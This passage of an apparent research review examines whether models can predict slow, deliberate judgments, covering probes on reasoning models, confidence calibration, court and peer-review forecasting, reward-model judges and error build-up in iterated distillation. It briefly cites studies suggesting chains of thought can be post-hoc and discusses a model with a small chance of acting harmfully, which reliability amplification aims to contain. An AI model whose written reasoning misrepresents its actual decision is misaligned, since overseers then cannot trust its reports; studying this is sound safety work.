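Garrabrant and colleagues proved this for any series of true claims that a computer can write out reasonably fast, even if proving them takes vastly longer. If a series instead mixes true and false claims with no pattern that a fast method could find, the prices approach the fraction of claims that are true. For example, if a hard-to-compute sequence of digits looks random to every fast method, the claim that the next digit is a 7 should end up costing about 10 cents.

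Logical inductors can also handle programs like D. Suppose a program answers yes exactly when the market's price for "this program will answer yes" is below 50 cents. A confident price would always be wrong. If a new program of this kind appears every day, a logical inductor's prices for them approach 50 cents, so it learns to treat them as unpredictable.

A logical inductor exists, and a computer can run one. Garrabrant and colleagues' algorithm adds one more trader each day and searches for prices at which the traders added so far can't make a profit. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, which also guarantees that Christiano's oracle exists, ensures that there are such prices as long as each trader responds smoothly to small price changes. The rules therefore don't allow a trader to switch abruptly from buying to selling at exactly 40 cents.

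The algorithm is far too slow to use. It finds the prices by brute-force search, and it keeps the traders within their budgets by checking combinations of true and false for the open claims. Forty claims have about a trillion combinations. The algorithm therefore cannot replace a fast predictor, although it can price claims about computations that would take even longer to run.

The guarantees also hold only eventually, with no useful limit on how long that takes. A logical inductor could give absurd prices to the first billion claims and still satisfy every theorem. The traders that correct its prices make money from claims that the process eventually settles, so if the claims were about what a panel of editors would conclude, somebody would have to keep running the panel to settle them.

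## Can a model tell in advance where long reasoning will end, and when its guess is unreliable?

If a question mostly needs recall, researchers can often read a model's eventual answer from inside the network before the model has written any reasoning, but if the answer depends on a chain of steps, they usually can't find it until the last step or two. Training can make a model's confidence fairly accurate on familiar kinds of question, but models are often confident and wrong on unfamiliar ones.

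### Looking for the answer inside the network

Each layer of a language model turns every token into a long list of numbers called activations. A probe is a small classifier that predicts something from these numbers, such as the model's eventual answer. Researchers keep probes simple so that their predictions depend on what the model has already computed, not on further computation by the probe.

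Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) built an especially simple probe in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*. They gave a model 500 yes-or-no questions and recorded its activations just before it started reasoning, along with its final answer. They averaged the activations separately for "yes" and "no" answers and took the difference. The probe's score on a new question is how closely the model's activations line up with that difference.

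The usual measure of such a probe is its AUC, the chance that it gives a higher score to a random "yes" case than to a random "no" case. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gives 1. These are averages over five small models with 1.5 to 9 billion weights:

| Task | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning | AUC of the probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this behaviour acceptable? | 86% | 86% | 0.996 |
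| Does this sentence contain an anachronism? | 78% | 80% | 0.996 |
| Is this sentence about sport plausible? | 72% | 82% | 0.91 |
| Does this conclusion follow? | 69% | 78% | 0.75 |

The probe did best on the tasks where reasoning hardly changed accuracy. The model could have answered those immediately, so the probe's early success isn't evidence that the model can foresee where a long argument will end. But the pattern doesn't hold for every comparison. On the logic task, Gemma 2 9B gained more from reasoning than any other model, and its answers were also the easiest to predict.

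### How far ahead the signal reaches

Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, used 12 tasks to probe Qwen3-32B and a smaller model they had trained on those tasks. In one task, Parity, the model counts through a list in writing to determine whether a certain digit appears an odd or even number of times. With one digit left to count, the probe's accuracy on the smaller model was 51%, no better than guessing. After the last digit, it was 97%.

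Parity is the switch problem in another form, so a single layer could in principle solve it. The network's fixed depth therefore doesn't explain this result. When the models had to answer Parity questions without reasoning, they did little better than guessing, which suggests that they had no answer yet for the probe to find.

A probe could still estimate the length of the parity reasoning from the start, because a longer list takes longer to count. It could also predict more of the upcoming words, because the counting follows a fixed pattern. In another task, the model traces links to find out whether two points are on the same loop. The length of that reasoning depends on the distance between the points, and the probe couldn't predict it well.

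On common-sense and general-knowledge questions, the probe detected some sign of the final answer early in the reasoning. But on almost every task, these early readings were right less often than the same model's immediate answers. Asking the model for an immediate answer would therefore be a better way to get a fast prediction than probing it at the start of its reasoning.

It is also hard to tell how much reasoning is left. Raaschou-Jensen, Fierro and Søgaard (2025), in *Real-Time Progress Prediction in Reasoning Language Models*, trained probes to predict which tenth of its reasoning a model had reached. The best probe was right 36% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing, but only 21% of the time on reasoning longer than 16,000 tokens. Some of that accuracy may come from detecting how much the model has already written, since a model that has written very little is probably near the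 beginning.

Much larger models show a similar split between recall and reasoning. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, and GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. On MMLU, probes could often predict the model's final answer almost immediately. When DeepSeek-R1 was asked what "New World Order" meant, the probe gave one option a probability above 90% before the reasoning began. That estimate didn't change as the model went through all four options three times. On GPQA-Diamond, the probes started close to chance accuracy and improved gradually as the model wrote.

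### Deciding whether to use a tool

*Therefore I am. I Think* seems to find much more foresight. In it, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) used a probe to predict whether a model would call an outside tool, such as a search engine. For each of two models on each of two benchmarks, the probe's AUC was above 0.90 before the model had written any reasoning. The signal weakened early in the reasoning and then recovered. The probe's prediction at the start matched its prediction at the end more than 80% of the time.

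This may be another case of an easy question. In one example, a user asks the model to play "Baby Shark", but the only available tool sets the volume. A model may need very little reasoning to notice that the tool can't play a song.

The researchers also tested whether the signal influences the decision. They shifted the activations in the direction that the probe associates with calling a tool, or in the opposite one. At the strongest settings, this reversed between 11% and 79% of decisions when the models reasoned first. In the "Baby Shark" example, the model's reasoning led it to set the volume to 100. So the signal affects what the model does. But the researchers kept the change in place during the reasoning, so the experiment doesn't show that the decision was settled beforehand.

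### Is it the task or the measurement?

Whether a probe finds an early answer depends on the task. Xu and colleagues used the same kind of probe throughout and found early answers on some tasks but not on others, as did Boppana and colleagues.

The results also depend on the type of probe. When Boppana and colleagues used ordinary probes that read one token at a time, the predictions were close to chance even on MMLU. Only probes that combined the activations from all the text so far could find the answer. A probe's failure is therefore weak evidence that the activations don't contain the information.

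Even a successful probe may be predicting only the model's next word, not its conclusion. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (Han, Kim and Jeon, 2026) tested probes on puzzles in which the model often mentions wrong candidates before it reaches the right one. Just before Qwen3.5-4B named a wrong candidate, a probe could predict that candidate 97% of the time. A similar probe trained to predict the final answer was right 22% of the time, compared with 19% for guessing. The final answer became easy to predict just before the model wrote it in its conclusion.

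But when Han and colleagues tested Qwen3-8B on MMLU with a probe that read all the text so far, the final answer was easier to find than the next candidate. The model, the task and the probe had all changed, so the researchers couldn't tell which change caused the reversal.

Probes can also predict whether an answer will be right without predicting the answer itself. In *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models*, David (2025) probed Qwen3-8B on maths problems after four tokens of reasoning and got an AUC of 0.84. Much of that score may reflect problem difficulty. Half of the problems were easy and half were hard, and the model solved 85% of the easy ones and 32% of the hard ones, so a probe that could only tell easy from hard would already have an AUC of about 0.77.

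The probe's AUC was still 0.77 among the easy problems and 0.72 among the hard ones, so the difference between the two groups doesn't explain all of its performance. But difficulty varied within each group, which may explain some of the rest. The model also had to stop after 512 tokens, and more than a third of its responses reached that limit, so the probe may partly have been predicting which responses would be cut off.

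Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, raised Llama 3.1 8B's average accuracy on 25 tasks from 46% to 85% by changing one set of activations just before it answered. The model wrote only about 19 tokens per question. This result isn't a forecast, because they needed the correct answer and a finished chain of thought to find the right change for each question. When they used the average change for a whole task instead, accuracy stayed at 46%.

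### How well does confidence match accuracy?

Suppose a model answers 100 questions. It gives 50 of its answers a 90% chance of being right, and 40 of them are. It gives the other 50 a 60% chance, and 30 of them are right. The first group is 10 percentage points less accurate than the model predicted, and the second is exactly as accurate as predicted. The average of these two gaps, called the calibration error, is 5 points, or 0.05.

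Giving every answer a 70% chance of being right would have reduced the calibration error to zero, but it wouldn't have helped anyone find the 30 mistakes. AUC, which measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, is about 0.62 for the model's original answers and would be 0.5 if every answer got 70%.

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath et al., 2022) found that models can predict whether they know an answer. Recent models can do this too, but not very well before they have worked on the problem. In *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models*, Kale (2026) asked GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 how likely they were to solve maths problems. The AUC of their stated confidence rose from 0.61 before they tried to 0.77 after they had answered, and their calibration error fell from 0.29 to 0.21.

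The calibration errors probably make these models look worse than they are in ordinary use. Kale selected the questions so that at most 65% of the answers were right, and a model that usually gets such problems right would seem overconfident on a set that includes so many of its failures. This selection affects AUC much less.

Kale also tried to distil the confidence measured after an answer into an estimate made before it. Kale trained one probe to score answers from the activations of five open models after they had answered, and a second to predict the first probe's score from the question alone. On logic questions, this raised the AUC of the early estimate from 0.63 to 0.70, close to the first probe's 0.72. On maths, it rose only from 0.63 to 0.65.

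How a model is trained strongly affects its confidence. In *CALIBER*, Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026) trained two models, with 7 billion and 30 billion weights, to solve maths problems. When they rewarded only correct answers, the models' stated confidence was almost useless for finding mistakes, with AUCs of 0.50 and 0.53.

They then added rewards for accurate confidence estimates. Before reasoning, the model predicted how often it would solve the problem over several attempts. After answering, it estimated how likely that answer was to be right. On similar maths problems, the calibration error of the second estimate fell to 0.03 for the smaller model and 0.02 for the larger one, with AUCs of about 0.8. Accuracy was only one or two points lower than with rewards for correct answers alone.

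Much of this improvement disappeared on SimpleQA, a set of obscure factual questions of which the models answered only about 5% correctly. The calibration error was 0.30 for the smaller model and 0.40 for the larger one, so the larger model gave its answers, on average, roughly a 45% chance of being correct. That is still far better than the version rewarded only for correct answers, which gave nearly all its answers a chance close to 100%.

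Probes also become less reliable on problems unlike those they were trained on. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, trained a probe to judge whether a model's intermediate answers were correct. Its calibration error was 0.03 on the kind of maths problem it was trained on and 0.28 on harder problems from the AIME competition. A probe trained on AIME problems had an error of 0.10 there, so the information was available, but the first probe hadn't learned to use it correctly.

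*Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) found that a reasoning model's stated confidence depends mostly on how committed it is to an answer, and less on whether the answer is right. Someone who relies on that confidence may therefore miss the mistakes to which the model is firmly committed.

### When to run the slow process

Evans, Saunders and Stuhlmüller proposed using confidence to decide when IDA should fall back on the slow process. The system always makes the fast prediction first and accepts it if the model is confident. Otherwise, it makes up to n further calls to the same model. They also suggested training a system to make this choice directly, by running both processes on every training question so that it can learn when the slow one is worth the extra computation.

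Suppose a platform has 1,000 claims to check. A full fact-check costs $200, a fast prediction costs almost nothing, and publishing a verdict that differs from the one a full fact-check would reach costs $1,000. The platform should pay for a full fact-check when the chance of a wrong prediction times $1,000 exceeds $200, which happens whenever the predictor is less than 80% confident.

Now suppose the predictor is 98% confident about 700 of the claims and 60% confident about the other 300. If it is calibrated, it will get 14 of the confident predictions wrong and 120 of the doubtful ones. The platform pays $60,000 to check the 300 doubtful claims and loses $14,000 on the 14 mistakes it doesn't catch. The total of $74,000 is much less than it would spend by relying on either process alone:

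| Method | Total cost if 98% of confident predictions are right | Total cost if only 70% are right |
|---|---|---|
| Fast predictor for every claim | $134,000 | $330,000 |
| Fact-check when confidence is below 80% | $74,000 | $270,000 |
| Fact-check for every claim | $200,000 | $200,000 |

Similar rules have worked in experiments where the slow process is a model's own written reasoning. Xu and colleagues let Qwen3-32B skip its reasoning if a probe predicted the answer with high confidence within the first five tokens. The model skipped it on 16% of the common-sense questions and none of the Parity problems, as a good rule should. Overall accuracy fell by only 0.03 percentage points, but the saving was small because the model skipped its reasoning on an average of only 2.8% of questions across the 12 tasks.

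Stopping the reasoning partway through saves more tokens. When Boppana and colleagues stopped DeepSeek-R1 once a probe's confidence reached 95%, they saved 68% of its tokens on MMLU and kept 97% of its original accuracy. On GPQA-Diamond, stopping at 80% confidence saved half the tokens and again kept 97% of the accuracy. The model still has to do some of the slow reasoning, so this method would be less useful for a fact-check that needs a verdict within seconds.

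The rule fails when the predictor is confident but often wrong, as the last column of the table shows. If the predictor is still 98% confident about those 700 claims but only 70% of its predictions are right, it makes 210 mistakes that the platform never checks. The platform then spends $270,000, more than if it had fact-checked everything. The 28-point gap between confidence and accuracy is as large as the average gap Zhang and colleagues found when they moved their probe to AIME problems.

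Raising the confidence threshold doesn't help here because the predictor gives its wrong answers the same confidence as its right ones. At any threshold up to 98%, the platform still accepts all 210 mistakes, and above that it has to fact-check every claim.

In one example, DeepSeek-R1 was asked what a short piece of code prints in Python 3. The probe favoured an answer that would have been right in Python 2, and its confidence rose to 90% as the model worked through the options. At step 38, the model identified which version the question was about and changed its answer. Stopping the model when the probe reached 90% confidence would have produced the wrong answer.

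The rule also leaves the predictor's high-confidence mistakes undetected, because the platform runs full fact-checks only on claims for which the predictor has low confidence. The platform could find such mistakes by also checking a random sample of the predictions it would normally accept.

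## How well do models predict judgments that took a long time to reach?

Models predict slow human judgments better than simple guessing does, but usually not by much. In civil lawsuits, one model's forecasts were right 61% of the time, while always naming the most common outcome would have been right 45% of the time. Models can be very accurate on clear cases, but even much more information may not help them on the hardest ones. No model can be perfectly accurate, because two panels that judge the same thing often disagree.

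### Eight minutes of thought

The most direct test is the 2018 study by Evans and colleagues, who tried to predict people's slow judgments mostly from their fast ones. Volunteers on a website read two kinds of statement and gave the probability that each statement was true.

Fermi questions, named after the physicist Enrico Fermi's rough estimates, compare two quantities. One asks whether the population of Moscow, multiplied by the smaller angle in degrees between the hands of a clock at 1:45, is less than 15 million. Volunteers weren't allowed to look anything up. But Moscow has more than 12 million people, so you can tell the answer is no once you see that the angle is more than two degrees.

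The Politifact questions were claims that PolitiFact had checked, such as one that a congressman had voted to spend $3 billion on a jet engine nobody wanted. Volunteers could search the web for these questions.

Everyone gave a fast answer and then had two chances to change it:

| Task | Fast judgment | Medium judgment | Slow judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fermi | 15 seconds | 60 seconds more | 180 seconds more |
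| Politifact | 30 seconds | 90 seconds more | 360 seconds more |

The researchers collected 18,577 judgments on Fermi questions and 7,974 on political claims, from about 600 people per task. The predictor had to predict the probability a particular person would give a particular statement after the full time. To simulate a shortage of slow judgments, the researchers also hid most of them from the training data, leaving as few as 3% of the training examples with one.

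They measured the error by squaring the difference between the predicted and the actual probability, then averaging:

| Predictor | Fermi | Politifact |
|---|---|---|
| Always guess 50% | 0.138 | 0.137 |
| Best method, all slow judgments available for training | 0.098 | 0.123 |
| Best method, 97% of them hidden | 0.112 | 0.127 |
| Average human answer to true or false statements, given the truth | 0.111 | 0.112 |

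The square roots of these numbers give the typical error. The best method reduced it from 37 percentage points to 31 on Fermi questions and from 37 to 35 on political claims.

With nearly all the slow judgments hidden, the best methods still achieved about two-thirds of that improvement. This is weak evidence that fast judgments can replace slow ones, because Evans and colleagues themselves called the dataset a poor test, partly because the slow judgments differed less from the fast ones than they had hoped. If people hardly change their minds, it is easy to predict the slow judgment from the fast one.

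The median volunteer also answered only five questions per task, so the researchers couldn't distinguish real differences between people from noise. And with fewer than 2,500 questions per task, the algorithms couldn't learn much from the questions. The method with the lowest error pooled other people's answers to the same question and ignored both the question's text and who was answering, so it would have no basis for predicting answers to a new question.

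The "slow" judgments, at eight minutes, also weren't very slow. Professional fact-checkers can spend days on a claim.

The study also came before modern language models. The researchers tried the language models of the time, which mostly memorised the small dataset. A current model could read the claim about the jet engine and make a decent guess at whether it was true. The last row of the table suggests how much that would help. Predictions based on the truth and on how people usually answer true and false statements had clearly lower error than the best method on political claims. They had higher error on Fermi questions, so it was more useful there to know which questions other people had found hard.

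### Predicting a researcher's conclusions

People can sometimes predict the conclusions of longer research quite well. *Part 2 Amplifying generalist research via forecasting* describes an experiment in which Elizabeth Van Nostrand, an independent researcher known for checking the claims in books, picked ten claims from a history of the Industrial Revolution. One was that Britain's legal climate favoured industrialisation more than continental Europe's did. Forecasters then predicted how credible she would find each claim after about 45 minutes of research.

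Van Nostrand spent six hours researching eight randomly chosen claims. The forecasters didn't know in advance which claims she would research, so they had a reason to try hard on all of them. Christiano's considered judgment proposal relies on the same kind of spot check.

The experiment scored forecasts by the logarithm of the probability they gave to her actual conclusion, so a perfect score is 0. A group of 19 people interested in forecasting averaged −0.5, roughly the score for giving a 70% chance to something that then happens. A second group, recruited from an online piecework site, scored about −4, which corresponds to a chance of roughly 5%. This group worked under several disadvantages and put in less effort, so the comparison isn't a fair test of ability.

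Van Nostrand's first guesses, made after three minutes per claim, also scored about −4, so a good crowd predicted her conclusions far better than she did. This may be partly due to overconfidence, since the scoring method heavily penalizes ranges that are too narrow.

This is encouraging, but eight claims is a very small sample. Van Nostrand also read the forecasters' sources and notes, with their opinions removed, before she reached her conclusions, so the forecasters may have influenced the answers they were trying to predict.

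Counting the value of everyone's time, a forecast from the 19 people cost about 20% more than asking Van Nostrand directly. Most of the benefit came from the first two predictions on each question, so a much smaller group might have done nearly as well. The experiment is better evidence that careful conclusions can be predictable than that predicting them saves money.

### Lawsuits

Court rulings are an obvious way to test models on slow judgments because courts publish so many. But using published rulings also makes it easy to reveal the outcome to the model by accident. Many studies give the model the facts as the court stated them in its decision, and judges often write those facts with the result in mind. The ruling may also have been in a language model's training data.

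It is hard to say how much memorisation of past decisions affects these results. *Multi-Legal-Bench* (2026) found no sign that models did better on decisions they could have seen in training, but its comparison couldn't rule out memorisation. In *Commit or Abstain?* (2026), the strongest models could often pick a court's holding from the case citation alone, which suggests they had memorised it. Yet removing names and citations from the full questions lowered scores by only 0.5 to 5.7 points.

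The best test uses cases that ended later than anything the model learned from. *Limits of Predictability in Civil Litigation* (Lera, Firouzi and colleagues, 2026) comes close to this with 102,721 civil cases from 12 American states. A language model extracted information from each court filing, and a separate statistical model learned to predict whether the plaintiff would win, lose or settle. The statistical model trained on the earliest 80% of cases and predicted the outcomes of the latest 20%, using only what was on file at the time. The language model could in principle have known how some of the cases ended, though few ordinary lawsuits get much coverage.

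The model's forecasts were right 61% of the time when it read the documents and 58% when it had only basic facts, such as the area of law and the type of parties. The most useful information was how similar earlier cases had ended, so the model didn't need to follow the legal argument.

When the model gave a win or a loss more than a 90% chance, it was right 95% to 97% of the time, but it made such predictions for only about one document in twenty. A system that accepted only those predictions and ran the slow process for everything else would save very little work.

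Lera and colleagues sorted the documents into 15 groups by how uncertain the full model was, to see where the extra information helped. They first compared the full and basic models on the documents where the two disagreed. In the least uncertain group, the full model was right in 90% of these disagreements and the basic model in 2%. In the most uncertain group, the basic model was right slightly more often. Across all the documents in each group, the extra information raised accuracy by up to nine points in easy and moderately hard cases but did not raise it in the hardest.

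Long cases were harder to predict from the beginning. Among cases of similar length, forecasts were about as uncertain late in the case as at the start, even though the model received every new filing. By contrast, the estimates of Evans's imaginary judge Alice moved towards her final answer as she worked.

Lera and colleagues can't tell whether the hard cases are unpredictable because the law doesn't determine their outcomes or because the parties know things that aren't on file. The difference matters a lot for a predictor of human oversight, because more information would help only if missing information is the problem. In addition, many of the outcomes are settlements, which depend on what the two sides will accept rather than on what a judge concludes.

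### The Supreme Court

The US Supreme Court hears fewer and harder cases. Stiglitz (2026), in *The Predictable Court*, trained Llama 3.1 70B on cases from the terms beginning in 2010 through 2023 and tested it on the next term. The model used information from the lower court's decision, the briefs and the oral argument to predict whether each justice would vote to reverse.

| Forecaster, 2024 term | Votes right | Cases right |
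|---|---|---|
| Always predict "reverse" | 65% | 73% |
| Earlier statistical model, retrained | 68% | 75% |
| Stiglitz's model | 74% | 82% |
| Crowd on a prediction website | 81% | 76% |

The model predicted case outcomes better than the crowd did, but the term had only 56 cases. It got 46 right, a small lead over the 41 that always predicting reversal would have got right. It also correctly predicted only 7 of the 15 cases in which the Court upheld the lower court, all of which the simple rule would have missed.

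The crowd predicted individual votes better, although it could use news commentary and wait until just before the ruling. Predicting votes and predicting winners are somewhat different skills. Feldman (2026) points out in *How Statistically Predictable Were 2025/2026 Term Supreme Court Argued Case Outcomes?* that a forecaster can get most of the votes right and still name the wrong winner if the mistakes include the deciding justices.

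The 2024 term came after Llama 3.1's release, so the model's original training data can't have included the rulings. But Stiglitz used other, unnamed language models to extract information from the documents, and their training data may have included some of the results.

*Predicting the Court* (Stillwell and Harrington, 2026) avoids most of this problem by testing GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 on every case argued in the 2025 term, which began after all four models were released. The models predicted some things surprisingly well, but much of their accuracy on individual justices came from patterns in which justices usually vote together. They also predicted too many ideological splits. In several politically charged cases, the Court instead avoided the big question and ruled on narrow, technical grounds.

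In Stiglitz's test a year earlier, the model did best on rulings issued in June, which are often the most controversial. It got 90% of them right, probably because the justices divided in familiar ways. A predictor that relies on those divisions will do well until the judges start thinking about the details of the case, which is when people would most want a prediction.

Listening to the deliberation can mislead people too. After the oral argument in one case from the 2025 term, reporters thought the justices would let police keep using warrants for the location data of every phone in an area. Feldman notes that the Court then ruled 6–3 that obtaining the defendant's records was a search, which surprised at least one commentator.

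Nobody can measure how often Supreme Court rulings would come out differently, because no second court hears the same cases. This is easier to measure in peer review, where a second group of reviewers can judge the same papers.

### Papers and grants

In 2021, the machine-learning conference NeurIPS sent some of its submitted papers to two separate committees. *APRES* (2026) reports that the committees made different acceptance decisions on 23% of these papers. This disagreement limits how well anyone can predict a committee's decision, though the limit isn't exactly 77%.

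If two committees disagree on about 23% of papers, the best possible predictor will get between 77% and 87% of verdicts right, unless it also knows who is on the committee and what they like. The limit is 77% if 46% of the papers are coin flips and every committee agrees about the rest. It is 87% if every paper has one more likely verdict and a 13% chance of getting the other.

*Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* (2026) tested a model on 230 papers from another conference, ICLR 2025. The model wrote metareviews, which weigh up a paper's reviews and recommend a decision. Its recommendations matched 72.6% of the conference's decisions, while rejecting every paper would have matched 53.5%.

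The conference accepted 107 of the papers. The model accepted 44 of those and rejected the other 63, and it made no other mistakes. The decisions were already public, so the model might have memorized some of them, but a model that had memorized them well wouldn't have rejected so many accepted papers. The more likely problem is that it applied the reviewing instructions too literally. If so, a model trained on past decisions could probably do better, because it would learn how strict the conference is in practice.

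*Style over Substance?* (2026) compared models with individual reviewers on 504 papers from ICLR 2026. It put all scores on a scale from 0 to 1 and measured how far each reviewer, human or model, was from the average of the paper's other human reviewers. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was off by 0.12 on average, and human reviewers by 0.17. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash were slightly further off than the humans.

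Claude's result is less impressive than it sounds, because a reviewer who gives every paper a middling score will rarely be far from the average, even without reading the papers. Claude's AUC for separating accepted papers from rejected ones is more informative. It was 0.71, where guessing gives 0.5. ICLR also publishes its reviews, so some of them may have been in the models' training data.

The models' confidence may not help to find their mistakes. In *Pre-review to Peer review* (2025), models that judged papers from their abstracts expressed varying confidence, but their confidence didn't meaningfully predict how close their scores were to the human scores.

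Grant panels' scores are even harder to predict. *Can Large Language Models Evaluate Grant Proposal Quality?* (2026) used data from a well-known study of Swedish medical grants in the 1990s. The models' scores had an average correlation of only 0.22 with the reviewers' scores, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means perfect agreement. Memorised answers can have contributed little to a correlation this low. For 26 proposals that two panels had scored, the panels agreed with each other about twice as strongly as the models agreed with them, so disagreement between people explains only part of the poor result.

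The models' scores also agreed with each other (0.34) more than with the reviewers' scores. Several models may give a proposal the same score just because they apply similar standards for what makes a good proposal.

Results from one panel may not carry over to the next. *Scoring Grant Applications with Large Language Models* (2026) found that agreement with experts varied substantially between models, prompts and rounds of funding. The best set-up matched the first reviewers' scores more closely than it matched the scores panel members gave later, although the panel scored only the stronger applications, which are harder to rank.

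### Groups that talk it over

A deliberative poll asks a random sample of the public for their opinions, gives them balanced information and time to discuss it with each other and with experts, and then asks again. *DeliberationBench* (2026) notes that average opinions often change substantially. A model that could predict the second set of answers would save a lot of organising.

*From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026) simulates a 2017 South Korean poll on whether to finish building two nuclear reactors. The researchers gave language models the survey records of real people, matched the simulated panel to the real one by age, sex and initial opinion, and had the simulated citizens debate in 83 groups of six.

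Before the deliberation, 57% of the real panelists who took a side wanted to finish the reactors, and afterwards 59% did. The four simulated panels were built to match the real one, but their initial support ranged from 29% to 70%. After three rounds of debate, it ranged from 31% to 49%, so all four got the majority wrong. A forecast of no change in the real panel's balance of opinion would have been off by two points.

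The poll's result had been public for years, so the models might have known it, but this evidently didn't help. The debate didn't help either, since simulated citizens who thought the question over alone matched the real panel about as well as those who argued with each other.

*Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results* (2026) found that discussion seldom changed what the members of simulated groups wanted. They mostly used it to justify their positions and agree on a way to decide. The decision then depended on whether the group had a leader, or on whether it used majority rule, the median or unanimity. Those rules also matter in real groups. A model that accounts for them can predict some verdicts correctly without predicting any change of mind, but it will miss cases where people persuade each other.

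### Judges that think before they score

Much of AI training already uses a reward model in place of a human judge. The reward model scores another model's responses, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. The simplest reward models score a response immediately, while reasoning reward models write out an assessment first. Comparing the two kinds shows how much a judge gains from deliberating.

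*Think Twice* (2025) tested both kinds on three benchmarks of response quality. These are the scores of a leading judge of each kind:

| Judge | RewardBench | RM-Bench | RMB | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B, scores at once | 95.1 | 70.9 | 70.5 | 78.8 |
| BR-RM-Qwen-14B, reasons first | 92.1 | 85.9 | 74.7 | 84.2 |

The fast judge was slightly better on RewardBench, where both did very well. The reasoning judge, though a fifth of the size, was 15 points better on RM-Bench, which tests whether a judge notices subtle mistakes. The two models had different training, so reasoning may not explain the whole difference. Reasoning also isn't enough by itself to produce a high score, since JudgeLRM-7B, a small reasoning judge, averaged only 64.3, below even the weaker fast judges.

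*Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) makes a cleaner comparison by turning reasoning on and off in the same small Qwen3 models. Reasoning helped in most categories, especially on the hard chat questions, where surface features tend to mislead a fast judge. It typically took less than three times as much computation as judging without reasoning.

More thinking seems to help less as judges improve. *OSReward* (2026) tested models that judge whether an AI agent has completed a task on a computer. More thinking raised the weakest judge's score by a few points and barely raised the scores of the best ones. Running the same judge again on the same input changed 6% to 9% of its verdicts, so even the best possible predictor would miss some verdicts from a single run. Having the judges vote didn't help because they tended to make the same mistakes, although in 99% of cases at least one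 judge was right.

Shared mistakes also make it less useful to pass a fast judge's doubtful cases to a slower one, which may find the same cases confusing. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) tested this with decision models as the fast judges. These models give a probability for each option without reasoning in writing. On three of nine datasets, a decision model was the most accurate single judge. The combination beat the best single judge by 2.4 points on medical answers and 1.8 on long answers to general questions, but by no more than a point on any other dataset. On one set of chatbot replies, it was 7.7 points worse.

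### Copying a judge into a smaller model

A fast judge can also learn directly from another judge. *Commit or Abstain?* tested this on legal questions in which a model must choose the right court holding or abstain if it isn't among the options. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B on 10,000 questions labelled with probabilities from a decision model called Jev.

| Model | Accuracy | Calibration error |
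|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B before training | 43.6% | 0.504 |
| Qwen3-8B trained on Jev's probabilities | 63.8% | 0.025 |
| Jev | 63.9% | 0.056 |
| Qwen3-8B trained on the correct answers | 74.9% | 0.023 |

The copy was almost as accurate as Jev, and its confidence was better calibrated. But the same small model scored 11 points higher when it was trained on the correct answers, so Jev's mistakes, not the model's size, limited the copy's performance.

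Jev doesn't write out any reasoning, so its copy had no long deliberation to leave out. Yu and colleagues distilled their judge from a model that does reason, and the copy agreed with people more often than the original did. But both were versions of Llama 2, which is a weak judge by current standards. Neither experiment tested how accurate the copy remains when another model is trained to score well with it.

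## What happens to prediction errors when distillation is repeated?

In IDA, each model helps produce the labels for the next one, so mistakes from one round end up in the next round's training data. Random mistakes do little harm because training averages out many of them and voting can remove most of the rest, but mistakes that follow a pattern build up. Models that train repeatedly on their own labels usually improve for a few rounds, then level off or get worse.

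### From 2% wrong to 40% wrong

Suppose a predictor gets 2% of subquestions wrong, and each new label depends on five of them. To judge Romney's claim, for instance, a fact-checker might ask for the state budget at the start and end of the term, the number of state employees at both times, and the rate of inflation. If the mistakes are independent and any one of them makes the label wrong, 9.6% of the labels will be wrong (1 − 0.98⁵).

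If the next predictor learns these labels perfectly, including the mistakes, it will be wrong 9.6% of the time. The probability that five of its answers are all correct is 0.904⁵, or about 60%, so 40% of the second round's labels are wrong. After a third round, 92% of the labels are wrong.

Voting can reverse this. If three predictors answer every subquestion independently, the majority is wrong only when at least two of them are. That happens with probability 3 × 0.02² × 0.98 + 0.02³, or about 0.12%, even if wrong answers always agree. Only 0.6% of the new labels are then wrong, but each label takes fifteen calls instead of five.

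But if the same 2% of subquestions mislead all three predictors, they agree on the wrong answer and the vote changes nothing:

| Wrong labels after | No voting | Vote of three, independent errors | Vote of three, shared errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 round | 9.6% | 0.6% | 9.6% |
| 2 rounds | 40% | 0.05% | 40% |
| 3 rounds | 92% | under 0.001% | 92% |

Three calls to one model will usually fall in between. If 1% of subquestions mislead every call and each call also makes random mistakes on another 1%, voting removes nearly all the random mistakes, but 5% of the new labels are still wrong. Voting on the moves of a puzzle also failed when models kept choosing the same wrong move.

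Even with independent errors, voting works only if the predictor's initial error rate is low enough, which in this example means below about 7%. A predictor that is wrong 10% of the time produces labels that are wrong 13% of the time despite the vote, and another round raises that to 22%.

The calculation has also assumed that each predictor copies its labels perfectly. If training adds mistakes on another 1% of questions every round, voting still keeps the predictor's error rate at about 1.2%. If it adds 2%, the error rate stays below 5% for eight rounds, so the process could easily look stable at first, but the rate then climbs to 28% by the fourteenth round.

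### Reliability amplification

Christiano described this problem in 2016 and proposed a remedy called reliability amplification. The main worry was a model that usually tries to help but has a small probability ε of doing something harmful. Combining many calls to such a model makes the result more capable, but it also makes it more likely that at least one call goes wrong. Christiano therefore wanted a separate step that brings the failure rate back down:

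1. Draw three copies of the model at random and let them discuss the question.
2. Ask each copy to propose an answer.
3. Let each copy vote for every proposal it approves of, and choose at random among the proposals with the most votes.

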